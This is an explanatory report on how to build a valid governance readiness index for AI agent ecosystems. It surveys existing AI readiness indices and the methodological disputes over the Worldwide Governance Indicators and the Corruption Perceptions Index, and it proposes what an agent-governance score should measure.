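# How to Build a Valid Governance Readiness Index for AI Agent Ecosystems

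## What is a governance readiness index, and which ones exist for AI?

A governance readiness index is a score, or a set of scores, for how well prepared a country, company or single deployment is to govern something, in this case AI agents. These are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on outside systems, with limited human input. For example, a ministry might hire a consultancy to assess how ready its country is for agents that buy, book and file on people's behalf, and receive a score of 61 out of 100.

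For that number to mean anything, the consultancy first needs to define the concept it is measuring, which specialists call the construct. "Ready" could mean that people have fast connections and will adopt agents quickly. It could also mean that somebody can halt an agent that has begun to file false tax returns, and a country can be strong on the first and weak on the second. The consultancy then needs indicators, which are single observed and coded quantities, such as whether the law obliges agent providers to keep logs. These indicators have to track the construct rather than national income, for example. The meaning of a score also depends on the scale. If 0 stands for the worst country in the sample and 100 for the best, a 61 only places a country between those two, and every country in the sample may still be unready.

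A composite index is a single score that its builders compute from several indicators by stated rules. Suppose the index is a plain average of four parts, and the country scores 95 for its rules, 80 for its ability to see what agents do, 49 for its ability to step in and 20 for putting harm right. Its total is 61. A neighbour that scores 61 on all four parts gets the same total, but it is much better prepared to help someone whose agent has just bought the wrong non-refundable ticket. If a second team used the same evidence, made equally defensible choices and arrived at 48, the ministry would have learned more about how much the score depends on its builders' choices than about its country.

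### Readiness, adoption, capability and outcomes

In this report, governance readiness means the existing capacity to set rules for agents, see what they do, intervene, and remedy harm. A draft bill or a strategy with a launch date does not count. The closest published definition is in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. It defines readiness as the degree to which a country is prepared to address the risks of the most advanced AI, assessed through "publicly verifiable arrangements". Because this definition includes how readiness is measured, a regulator that does good work but publishes nothing will look unready. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that failure to find evidence of an arrangement does not show that it is missing.

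What counts as an AI agent also depends on the definition used. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a product only if it can do most of a task alone, pursue a high-level goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions. A chatbot that books flights may therefore qualify, but one that only answers questions about them does not.

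The ministry has to consider the whole agent ecosystem because agents do not work alone. The ecosystem includes the agents, their developers, deployers and users, the protocols and services that connect them, and the bodies that oversee them. For a hotel booking, that could mean a model from one firm, a product from another, the hotel's reservation system, a payment service and a consumer authority. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they examined run on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A fault in one model could therefore affect many products at once, and a score for a single product would not reveal this. They also found that most of the agents do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI, so the hotel may not know that software made the booking.

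People often mistake other things for readiness, especially adoption, which is how many people or firms use a technology. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, drew on OECD data to report that 36.8 percent of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI tools in 2025, as did over 75 percent of students aged 16 and up. Those figures don't measure whether anyone oversees the tools. If anything, heavy use makes readiness harder to achieve, because the same regulator has more to oversee. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a test of the records that running agents leave behind, follows the same principle that testers should not infer mature governance from the use of agents.

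The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries with data as of 2023, and the IMF says it measures preparedness to adopt AI. Its 29 indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and the number of science graduates. Only two cover regulation and ethics. One is how well the legal framework adapts to digital business models, and the other combines government effectiveness with voice and accountability. Both rest on surveys of perceptions. The index is a simple average of four dimensions, so these two indicators make up a quarter of the score. A score of 0.61 would therefore mostly reflect a country's broadband, schooling and trade, not its readiness to govern AI agents. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries.

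AI capability, meaning how good a country is at building AI or how good an agent is at its tasks, causes more trouble because indexes so often combine it with governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on four pillars, the first of which is the level of AI development, covering research, infrastructure and industry. It includes this pillar because its design principle is that governance should match development. High-income countries average 48, 71, 58 and 43 on the four pillars, and middle-income countries average 24, 72, 38 and 46. If the pillars count equally, the high-income group leads by 10 points overall, and 6 of those points come from its higher level of AI development.

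The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote for the consultancy Oxford Insights, ranks the United States first and credits its private sector, research institutions and computing infrastructure. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the 2025 edition measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. China rose from 23rd to 8th between the last two editions. Iida and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence of Chinese progress, and they may well be right, but because the definition of readiness also changed, it is hard to tell how much of the rise reflects progress in China.

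The gap between capability and readiness is easier to see in a single agent. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, points out that an agent can solve its tasks and call its tools fluently even if nobody has approved it, monitors it or can roll it back.

The ministry ultimately cares about governance outcomes, such as how many people lose money to a faulty agent, how quickly someone stops it, and who gets compensation. Readiness ought to improve outcomes, but a country can have good outcomes with low readiness, or bad outcomes with high readiness. A country with very few agents will have very few agent incidents, however weak its institutions. This may be part of why middle-income countries score slightly higher than rich ones, 72 to 71, on the governance-environment pillar of the AGILE Index; Zeng and colleagues attribute the advantage to lower exposure to AI risk. The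 opposite case appears in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares governments from a human-rights standpoint. The index penalizes countries for serious violations involving AI, but acknowledges that they may still do relatively well on its other dimensions.

There is also a gap between having rules and enforcing them. The World Economic Forum's article on AI indices, *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI*, mentions countries with strong strategy documents and weak enforcement. An index that counts documents would rank those countries near the top.

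### How builders construct one

The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It sets out ten steps for building an index.

1. **Theoretical framework.** Define the concept and its parts, as the basis for choosing and combining indicators.
2. **Data selection.** Choose indicators for soundness, measurability, country coverage, relevance and their relation to one another.
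3. **Imputation of missing data.** Decide how to fill gaps, and look at extreme values.
4. **Multivariate analysis.** Study how the indicators move together before settling on a method.
5. **Normalisation.** Put indicators with different units on a common scale.
6. **Weighting and aggregation.** Combine them according to the framework, and decide how far strength on one may make up for weakness on another.
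7. **Robustness and sensitivity.** Vary the choices made so far and see how much the result moves.
8. **Back to the real data.** Make sure that a reader can take the total apart again.
9. **Links to other variables.** Compare the index with other published measures.
10. **Presentation and visualisation.** Choose a display with care, since it affects how people interpret the result.

Index builders still follow the list. The OECD, for example, used it for an index of fiscal advocacy. Most of the ministry's doubts about its score of 61 relate to a particular step. Whether "ready" means quick to adopt or able to govern has to be settled at step 1, and careful work at step 6 can't make up for getting it wrong. Step 8 would have revealed the score of 20 for putting harm right.

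The Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators compares a composite indicator to a mathematical model, whose construction depends more on craftsmanship than on universal scientific rules. It warns that an index can disguise serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent. It also describes a disagreement over whether to combine indicators into a single score, without taking a side. Supporters argue that a single score can capture something real and that journalists and politicians pay attention to it. Opponents would stop at a good set of indicators, because the weights used to combine them are arbitrary. For AI agents the opponents have a good case, at least for now. Nobody has much experience of which parts of agent governance matter most, so any weights would be guesses, though ministers with little time will still ask for a single score.

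### The instruments in use

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*, divide country indices into those that measure capacity or readiness to use AI and those that measure governance and values, and place their own in the second group. The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index in February to measure national AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's own recommendation on AI. Other instruments assess companies and products. Besides their own index, Staufer and colleagues mention the AI Safety Index, which grades the leading AI companies on their safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of large models on how much they disclose. Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index assesses a single deployment.

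| Level | Instrument | Published by | Unit scored | Indicators | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights; Iida and colleagues | 195 countries | 69 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public |
| Country | AGILE Index 2025 | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and three partners; Zeng and colleagues | 40 countries | 43 | Whether AI governance keeps pace with AI development |
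| Country | Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | Adeleke and colleagues | Countries | 38 | Whether governments turn commitments on responsible AI into rules and action |
| Country | AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 countries | 29 | Preparedness to adopt AI |
| Country | OECD.AI Index | OECD | OECD member countries | 28 | National AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's AI recommendation |
| Country | Frontier AI governance readiness assessment | World Internet Conference | 24 countries | 22 | Gaps in preparedness for the risks of advanced AI |
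| Company or product | AI Agent Index 2025 | Staufer and colleagues | 30 agent products | 45 fields, no total | A public record of agents' features and safeguards |
| Company or product | AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | AI companies | — | Comparison of safety practices |
| Company or product | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford-led academic team | Model developers | — | Comparison of disclosure |
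| Single deployment | ProofAgent Index 2026 | Bousetouane | One agent in one setting | 4 dimensions | Whether to release the agent |

The word "index" covers very different things here. The AI Agent Index is a catalogue that describes each product in 45 fields, which its team filled in from public information and correspondence with developers. It does not rank the products. The ProofAgent Index is a release test that combines an agent's behaviour, the quality of the instructions and data around it, its compliance evidence and the organisation's control over it. It also has a gate, a minimum requirement that caps the score if the agent fails it, so a prohibited use blocks release regardless of the other results. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software computes the score, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

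None of these can simply replace another. A country may have many well-governed deployments but no regulator able to act when one goes wrong, and a hospital in a country with a capable regulator may still have no one responsible for its AI agent.

### Where agents come in

None of the 38 indicators in the Global Index on Responsible AI, or of the IMF's 29, is specific to agents. Several of the instruments that do mention agents use "readiness" in a different sense.

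*Making Agentic AI Work for Government: A Readiness Framework* (World Economic Forum, April 2026) rates government tasks, not countries, on their readiness for AI agents. According to Ommundsen's *Where should governments start with agentic AI*, the Forum worked with the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin and the consultancy Capgemini to map 70 government functions by how much public value agents could add and how complex it would be to deploy them responsibly. Half of the functions had high or medium readiness, and appointment management and document validation rated particularly well. There is clear demand for such a map, since 90 percent of the 350 public-sector organisations in a Capgemini survey plan to explore or deploy agents within two to three years. The ministry could use the map to decide which of its own services to hand to agents first, after adjusting the ratings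 for local conditions as Ommundsen recommends, but not to find out whether anyone in the country can stop a private agent that files false claims.

Salesforce, a software company, also publishes a readiness index that mentions agents. Salesforce sells agents to businesses, and customers who feel ready are more likely to buy, so its choice of indicators needs more scrutiny than a statistical office's would.

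A search of research preprints found no country-level index devoted to the governance of AI agents, but a government, consultancy or vendor may have published one elsewhere.

The nearest thing to a readiness index for AI agents is one of the 22 indicators in the World Internet Conference's assessment, which has a cutoff of August 31, 2026. The indicator covers agents' permissions, who is responsible for agents, and how their actions can be traced. It uses six of the assessment's 130 yes-or-no facts to place each country in a tier from S (the highest) to D. A country gets a B if an official document sets requirements specifically for agents. To get an A, it must also limit agents' identity, permissions or tool use, or require human oversight of high-risk operations. In addition, since 2024 an authority must have issued a warning about a specific agent product, investigated one or ordered a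 correction. About a third of the 24 countries reached S or A, compared with about two-thirds for setting AI standards.

None of the six facts concerns remedies for people harmed by an agent. The assessment does include public complaints channels, but for AI in general and under a different indicator.

It takes the non-aggregators' approach, giving tiers indicator by indicator without adding them up, with a request that readers not treat the sample as a ranking. Several people who worked on it, including Zeng and Lu, also produced the AGILE Index, which scores and ranks 40 countries. The ministry from the opening case would therefore get no overall score like its 61, and if its country is not one of the 24 covered, it would get no tiers either. It could still use the published criteria to code the six facts itself, which would cost much less than the consultancy.

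## What did the disputes over governance and corruption rankings establish?

Researchers have argued for decades about scores that rate countries on governance or corruption, and those arguments have already covered most of the mistakes that an index of AI agent governance could make. Two sets of scores have attracted most of the criticism. The Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which World Bank economists first published in 1999, rate over 200 economies on six aspects of governance. The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which the campaign group Transparency International has published since 1995, rates how corrupt a country's public sector appears to be. Both combine surveys and expert ratings from other organisations, so both are based on perceptions.

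According to *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024), the US Millennium Challenge Corporation uses the WGI and other indicators to decide which countries can receive its aid. Credit-rating agencies also use WGI scores in their models of whether a government will repay its debts.

### How the Worldwide Governance Indicators work

The WGI defines governance as "the traditions and institutions by which authority in a country is exercised" and divides it into six dimensions. Voice and accountability and political stability concern how governments gain power, answer for it and keep it. Government effectiveness and regulatory quality concern how well they make and carry out policy. The rule of law and the control of corruption concern respect for institutions. Each dimension gets its own score, and the WGI's creators refuse to add the six together, partly because the total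 would be too broad to interpret.

Defenders of perception-based rankings give four reasons for using perceptions. People and firms act on what they believe about the courts or the police. Corruption leaves no paper trail. Perceptions can reveal the gap between the law and what officials do. They are also harder to game than a list of laws, and gaming later damaged Doing Business, the World Bank's ranking of business regulation.

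*The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the current method. It draws on 35 sources, of which 14 survey households or firms and 21 collect expert ratings. More than 400 questions from these sources are assigned to the six dimensions, so a question about media freedom, for example, goes to voice and accountability. The method then puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, which turns a 2 on a scale of 1 to 4 into 0.33. It averages the answers within each source, so that a provider with twenty questions on corruption has no more influence than one with two.

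To combine the sources they use an unobserved components model, which treats each source as an imperfect signal of something that nobody can observe directly. For one country and one source, the model is:

score from the source = α + β × (governance + error)

Here α and β convert each source's units into common ones, because one source may score almost every country 6 or higher on a 0-to-10 scale while another uses the whole scale. Governance is expressed on a scale where the average country sits at 0 and nearly all countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. The error covers raters' mistakes and the mismatch between a source's narrow question and the broad dimension being measured. Its variance, σ², differs from source to source.

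The estimate for a country is a weighted sum of its converted scores:

estimate = sum of w × (score − α) / β

w = (1/σ²) / (1 + sum of 1/σ² over all the country's sources)

A source with a small error variance therefore gets a large weight. The 90 percent margin of error is:

± 1.64 / √(1 + sum of 1/σ²)

Suppose three sources rate a country and their converted scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 2.0. If their error variances are 0.5, 1 and 2, their weights are 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, and the estimate is 1.0. The simple average is 1.33. The model's estimate is lower because the weights add up to only 0.78, and the missing 0.22 pulls the country towards the world average of 0. This pull is stronger for countries with few sources. The margin of error is ±0.77, so the country could be anywhere from slightly better than average to among the best in the world.

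That margin depends on how many sources cover the country and how precise they usually are, not on the scores themselves. Two countries with the same sources get the same margin, even if the sources agree closely about one and contradict each other about the other. The model also has to estimate each source's precision, mostly from how well the source agrees with the others, because the true values can't be observed.

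Even so, reporting a margin of error at all was an advance, and it gives readers reason to be cautious about annual rankings. Kaufmann and Kraay found that only 0.2 percent of one-year changes in WGI scores were statistically significant, compared with 13 percent of changes over the 27 years from 1996 to 2023.

### What the 2025 revision changed

In 2025 the World Bank moved the WGI to a new team, which released a revised version that December. The old model fixed the global average at zero every year, so scores showed only how countries compared with one another and would not have changed if every government had improved by the same amount. In the new model the global average can change over time, while α, β and σ² stay constant for each source.

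The new team also added a scale from 0 to 100 with fixed ends. A country would get 100 if every globally representative source gave it the highest possible rating, and 0 if every one gave it the lowest. A country's score therefore no longer depends on which other countries are in the sample. But 100 only means that raters could not have been more favourable. It doesn't represent a standard of adequate governance, which a ministry needs to judge whether it is ready for AI agents.

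Jiang and colleagues also dropped three sources, including the US State Department's report on human trafficking, which a single national government produces. They added three household surveys (the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer), removed 27 political indicators and allowed one indicator to count towards two dimensions. They then recalculated every score back to 1996.

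In five of the six dimensions, these changes to sources and indicators explain most of the difference between the old and new scores for 2023. The new model mattered more only for regulatory quality, and weighting mattered less than either. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the model's weights with equal ones, the resulting scores correlated with the model-weighted scores at 0.97 or higher. Leaving out any single source gave correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. These tests suggest that the scores depend little on the weights or on any one source, but dropping sources one at a time won't reveal an error that most of them share.

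### How the Corruption Perceptions Index works

The CPI is simpler. The 2025 edition, published in February 2026, uses 13 sources. According to Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note*, a country needs ratings from at least three of them, and its score is the plain average of the standardised ratings, rounded to a whole number. Each score comes with a standard error and a confidence interval, which widen as the country's sources differ more. The WGI's margin does not account for this disagreement. But if a country has only three sources and all three make the same mistake, the CPI's interval will be narrow around a wrong score.

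Until 2012, a country's CPI scores were not properly comparable from year to year. Until then, Transparency International had matched countries by their ranks in each source, so a country's score could change because others entered or left the sample. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025) credits the 2012 changes with making comparison over time possible.

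The new method subtracts a source's 2012 average from its rating of a country and divides by the source's 2012 standard deviation. It then converts the result to a 0–100 scale on which the 2012 average was about 45 and the standard deviation about 20. A country one standard deviation above a source's 2012 average therefore gets about 65 from that source, whatever the year of the rating. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* warns readers not to compare these scores with those from before 2012.

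The redesign made perceptions of corruption comparable over time, but not corruption itself. In announcing the latest edition, *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026), Transparency International said that "Corruption is worsening globally", while the index shows that experts and business people think so. They may be right, but critics of these indices have asked whether such perceptions can support claims about corruption itself.

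### Did anyone define what the scores measure?

In *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, the WGI's founders, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), grouped the objections in four papers into eleven critiques and rejected all of them as "conceptually incorrect or empirically unsubstantiated". The most basic critique was about construct validity, the degree to which scores reflect the concept they are meant to measure and nothing else.

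Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, asked whether users of the WGI were relying on "wrong data, rather than poor data". She criticized the builders for combining hundreds of variables without a prior theory of what the six dimensions are. She wanted evidence that each dimension was soundly defined and that its score correlated with what it should and not with what it shouldn't. She also objected to treating perceptions as noisy signals of governance. *Is Good Governance Good for Development?* recounts her argument that people's sense of the risk of crime can be quite different from the level of crime, and that trust in a government does not necessarily match how well it administers.

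Half of the founders' answer is very good. In *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009) imagined a theory that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. Their own corruption measure has a correlation of −0.06 with alphabetical order, so it would fail a test based on that theory. The alphabetical order of the World Bank's three-letter country codes has a correlation of 0.85 with it and would pass. Researchers can't test a theory with measures they chose because they fit it. For example, a researcher who believes that corruption harms growth, and therefore picks the corruption measure with the strongest link to income, will find that corruption harms growth.

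The rest of their answer is weaker. They argued that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, that any reasonable definition would do, and that Thomas was free to build her own index. That is fair among academics, but a definition decides which questions go into the score, so it is more important for builders to defend theirs when scholars don't agree on one.

The WGI's rule-of-law dimension, for example, includes the likelihood of crime and violence. Crime may be part of a failure of the rule of law, a result of that failure, or the result of a separate cause such as poverty. *Measuring governance*, a later article in the journal that published Thomas, lists this mixing of causes, characteristics and consequences as a harm of combining perceptions without clear concepts. An index of agent governance that counted incidents involving agents alongside regulators' powers would repeat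 the mistake.

The founders' warning also applies to their successors. Jiang and colleagues removed some of the 27 political indicators because the literature showed only weak links between them and economic outcomes. They removed freedom of assembly, although they call it fundamental to democratic governance. Anyone who now uses voice and accountability to test whether democracy helps growth will be using a measure whose indicators were chosen partly for their links to economic outcomes. Choosing indicators this way is a bad principle to copy, even though the practical effect here is small, since the affected scores with and without the removed indicators correlate at 0.99.

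### Six dimensions or one?

A country's six WGI scores tend to rise and fall together. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Langbein and Knack (2010) used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many observed ones, and path analysis, which estimates how variables might influence each other. They concluded that the six indicators seem to measure "the same broad concept". If so, comparing a country's scores for rule of law and control of corruption reveals little about how the two differ.

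Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010) replied that strong correlations don't show what causes them. Education and earnings are also correlated, but that doesn't make them the same thing. Corruption could be high because citizens can't hold officials to account, or both could follow from some deeper quality of government. They pointed out that Langbein and Knack tested these two explanations using the same correlations, so both explanations were bound to fit.

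They were right about the statistics. However, if the correlations can't show that the six dimensions are the same, they also can't show that the dimensions are distinct, and the burden of proof should fall on whoever publishes six scores. Some of the correlation also comes from how the scores are constructed, because the same organisations, and sometimes the same analysts, rate a country on several dimensions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that counting an indicator twice "mechanically increases the correlation" between dimensions.

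The best evidence that an index's dimensions are separate would be countries that score high on one and low on another for reasons an outsider can check. For example, a country could have detailed rules on logging by AI agents but no way to get a refund. If the index's builders find no real cases like this after scoring 40 countries, their four dimensions probably measure the same thing.

### Do raters reward growth?

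Kurtz and Schrank (2007) argued in the *Journal of Politics* that a halo effect contaminates the WGI, because analysts who see an economy booming may assume that its government works well. They predicted countries' government effectiveness scores from income per person, education, population, and growth over the previous two years. Faster recent growth was associated with higher scores even after they controlled for the other three factors.

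Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi had circulated their answer in 2006, ahead of the journal issue. In *Growth and Governance*, they first ran 42 regressions, repeating the analysis for all six dimensions in seven different years. Recent growth had a significant positive effect in 32 of them, so the pattern was not limited to one indicator. They then used the logarithm of income, which fits the data better, and replaced the education measure with school enrolment, which let them include about 150 countries instead of about 100. After these two changes, growth had a significant positive effect in only six of the 42 regressions and a significant negative effect in seven.

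They also offered an explanation for the original result that did not depend on biased ratings. Good governments may produce growth over decades, and a country that has grown for twenty years has probably grown in the last two as well. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the original analysis of government effectiveness, the effect of recent growth disappeared in four of the five years tested. They calculated that even on Kurtz and Schrank's own terms, the halo effect accounted for only 1.6 to 5.6 percent of the differences between countries.

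This answer makes a large bias from recent growth unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against a bias from wealth, because both sides held income per person constant. If raters assume that rich countries are well governed, the regressions would attribute the effect of that assumption to income and would not reveal the bias.

Kurtz and Schrank also argued that the WGI reflect the views of business people, who tend to dislike taxes and regulation. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with the government effectiveness ratings from a large survey of executives. If business had its own view of good government, the executives' ratings should agree with those of other firms but not with those of citizens. They correlated at 0.70 with a survey of citizens across 23 African countries, and at 0.74 and 0.43 with two other surveys of firms. Business bias therefore doesn't seem to dominate the ratings,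 although citizens and executives can share a mistaken belief.

### Do the sources copy one another?

Arndt and Oman's *Uses and Abuses of Governance Indicators* (2006), a study for the OECD Development Centre, raised the most damaging objection to the model. The model assumes that its sources make independent errors, so the margin of error shrinks with each new source. Expert raters, however, read the same newspapers, consult the same reports and look at each other's scores.

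Suppose two sources each have an error variance of 1. The formula gives a margin of error of ±0.95. If the second source copied the first, there would be only one independent source, and the margin should be ±1.16. Copying would also distort the weights, because the model treats agreement as a sign of precision and gives more weight to sources that agree.

The WGI's builders have long accepted that this could happen. They exclude ratings that openly draw on other ratings, which is why the CPI is not among their sources. Kaufmann and Kraay also devised a test, reasoning that commercial risk-rating firms might copy one another but are less likely to copy surveys of executives. For every year since 2005, they compared how closely four such firms agreed with each other and with two executive surveys. In five of the six dimensions, the firms agreed with each other no more than with the surveys,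 and their agreement did not grow over time.

They describe this evidence as "suggestive, not conclusive", which is about right. The test can detect copying among the rating firms, but not an error that the firms and the executives share, because a shared error would raise both sets of correlations. Both groups might, for example, have heard for years that a country is corrupt. Outsiders have trouble investigating further because some of the data are commercial. Thomas found that a one-year subscription to one of the proprietary datasets would cost an academic $10,000.

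### What happened when researchers measured corruption directly

The arguments so far mostly compare perceptions with other perceptions. A few researchers measured corruption itself, or at least people's experience of it.

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. The study also surveyed suppliers about local prices and villagers about wages. It counted the gap between this independent estimate of a road's cost and the cost village officials had reported as missing money, which averaged roughly a quarter of the cost. Separately, interviewers asked villagers whether they thought there was corruption in the project.

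The villagers could tell corruption in the road project from other corruption in the village. But a 10 percent rise in missing spending was associated with a rise of only about 0.8 percent in the likelihood that a villager suspected any corruption in the project. Villagers could notice inflated prices, so officials mostly hid the theft by claiming for materials they never delivered, which was harder to see. The villagers' errors were also systematic, since people in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption even though less money was missing.

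Foreign experts who rate corruption across a whole country judge it from a distance, and Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2010) tested their accuracy. *Are International Databases on Corruption Reliable?* used household surveys of more than 35,000 people in the main cities of eight African countries, and asked a few hundred experts to predict the answers. About 13 percent of residents said that they had been victims of petty corruption in the past year, while the experts guessed around half. The countries where the experts expected the most corruption were also not the ones where residents reported the most.

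The study covers only small bribes, and residents can't see a minister taking a cut of an oil contract. That is a good reason not to replace expert ratings with household surveys, but it doesn't explain the experts' errors in this study, because they were asked to predict the households' answers.

Donchev and Ujhelyi's *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?* (2014) extended the comparison to a broad set of countries. It compared the main corruption indices with the International Crime Victims Survey, which asks people whether an official has asked them for a bribe or expected one. Reported experience of bribery predicted the indices only weakly. Rich countries, democracies and countries with a Protestant tradition looked cleaner in the indices than their residents' experience would suggest. Large countries looked worse, apparently because raters respond to the total number of scandals rather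 than the number per person.

In the halo dispute, Kaufmann and colleagues had shown that two years of growth barely move the scores, but the bias that Donchev and Ujhelyi found comes from long-standing prosperity and reputation. Grand corruption could explain part of the gap if poor countries have more of it than their residents' dealings with minor officials would show, but it is hard to see why it would explain the gap associated with religion.

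Perception data can still be useful. If investors avoid a country because they think it is corrupt, their belief matters whether or not it is true. But it is a mistake to treat a score that reports such beliefs as a measurement of corruption.

### What carries over to AI agents, and what doesn't

Based on these disputes, the ministry with a score of 61 could ask its consultants several questions. The most important is whether they wrote down what each part of the index means before choosing the indicators, in enough detail to rule out some evidence. The WGI's founders could defend their definitions only as reasonable, and fifteen years later a new team was still moving indicators between dimensions.

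A narrow margin of error can mean that the evidence is good or only that the analysts relied on the same source, so the ministry should also check whether the ratings are independent. The risk of shared sources is higher for AI agents than for corruption, because there are few public documents on agent governance and everyone who rates a country will start from them. If ten ratings are all based on one national strategy, the ministry should count them as one source.

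A builder who changes the method should recalculate the old scores with it, as the WGI's team did in 2025. Otherwise readers cannot tell how much of a change in score comes from the new method, as with China's jump in the Government AI Readiness Index.

The builder should also check some of the scores against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as Olken's engineers did with samples of road. For agents, someone could file a complaint about an agent's mistaken purchase and see whether an authority does anything. Even a few such checks would help, especially if they include rich countries with good reputations, where Donchev and Ujhelyi's results suggest raters will be too generous.

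The case for surveying people does not carry over to AI agents. When the CPI appeared, business people had long experience of paying or refusing bribes, and households had long dealt with the police and the courts. Their answers were biased and imprecise, but they were based on experience. Hardly anyone has experience of governing AI agents. Few regulators have investigated an agent product, and fewer citizens have tried to get their money back after one made a mistake.

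An expert rating a country's ability to stop a faulty agent will fall back on available information such as the country's wealth, the general reputation of its civil service, or the quality of its AI strategy. More sophisticated statistics won't solve this. The model behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators estimates a source's precision from its agreement with other sources, and the models that the democracy project V-Dem uses to adjust for differences between its expert coders depend on the coders knowing something about the cases. When the experts are all guessing from the same reputation, they will agree, and the reported margin of error will be small.

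## What should a score for an AI agent ecosystem describe?

Experts rely on reputation when nobody has told them exactly what to rate. The ministry's consultants can reduce this guessing by defining "governance of agents" in enough detail that two raters with the same evidence would look for the same things. Political scientists have faced this task for decades, mostly with democracy, and *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out a method that works well for agent governance too.

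Adcock and Collier distinguish four levels. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term, and the systematised concept is the definition that a researcher picks from that range. Below these are the indicators, which are any procedures for scoring cases, and then the scores. A measurement is valid if the scores capture the researcher's definition. Whether that definition is the right one is a separate question. If the economy minister objects that the score of 61 ignores how fast firms are adopting agents, he wants a different concept, so better indicators won't satisfy him.

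### From a phrase to a score

"Governance of agents" has several meanings. To a bank's security chief, it means the bank's internal controls. Civil servants may take it to mean governing with the help of agents, the subject of the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, which a working group of government officials published in September 2026. The article says that agents' capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for keeping them safe, but it is mainly about how governments should use agents.

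Definitions of "agent" also vary. The officials adopt the OECD definition of agentic AI, which covers systems in which several agents coordinate, so it might exclude a single agent that books hotels. Staufer and colleagues would include that agent. If an index took its rules from one source and its product data from the other, the rules and the data would cover different sets of systems.

The ministry could define readiness as the country's existing capacity to govern the agents that its people and firms use, across the four parts its consultants scored (rules, seeing what agents do, stepping in and putting harm right). The consultants could then write indicators, such as whether a public authority can order a provider to suspend an agent. This could score 0 if no authority has the power, 1 if an authority has it but has never used or rehearsed it, and 2 if an authority has done either.

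Adcock and Collier suggest checking whether a set of indicators omits something important or includes something that doesn't belong. For example, they cite Paxton's finding that several well-known researchers defined democracy as including votes for everyone but checked only whether men could vote. An index meant to cover remedies would have the same flaw if it included no data on refunds or complaints.

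Scores can also reveal a mistake in an indicator or in the definition behind it. If the consultants count suspension orders, a country full of faulty agents will outscore one whose agents rarely go wrong, and they should rewrite the indicator. Sometimes the definition is at fault. Researchers who defined democracy by its elections noticed that in parts of Central and South America the army still controlled some areas of policy under elected governments. Many of them added the condition that an elected government must have real power to govern. The ministry has a similar problem. Its regulator could have every power it wants over domestic firms and still be helpless if citizens' agents all come from abroad, so the ministry's definition covers the agents in use in the country, whoever makes them.

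### What somebody has to be able to do

The definition is still too broad to score, but an example helps break it down. If an agent files a false tax return for a small shop, the tax office needs to find out which agent filed it and on whose behalf, so agents need identities. Somebody must also have set limits on the agent's authority, so that it is clear whether the agent could file without the owner's approval. Reconstructing what happened requires logs that an outsider can audit. Only continuous monitoring will show whether the same fault is affecting thousands of other shops, and the company that spots the pattern has to report the incident to somebody who can warn them.

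Somebody also has to be able to interrupt the agent before it files the next return. The owner, who has been fined, needs to know who is liable and how to get the money back. The false figure may have come from another company's bookkeeping agent. If both agents followed their instructions correctly, the fault lies in how they interact.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and its companion report on agents gives a longer list, with ten principles. An agent should have only the permissions that its current task needs, an identity that others can trace, and records that an auditor can check. Developers and deployers should test it before release ("validated deployment"), harden it against attackers ("adversarial resilience") and keep groups of agents stable. Once it is running,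 people should be able to oversee it, interrupt it, understand its decisions and check that it still behaves as it did when its testers approved it.

This list has counterparts for six of the eight functions from the tax case, but not for incident reporting or redress. Casper and Mindermann put liability among the open questions and call for better incident reporting only as a research topic. The gap makes sense given their audience, since under each principle they assign tasks to model developers, agent developers, deployers, cloud platforms or outside evaluators, and never to a regulator or a court. An index that copied the ten principles would make a good checklist for engineers, but it would not cover redress for the shop owner who was fined.

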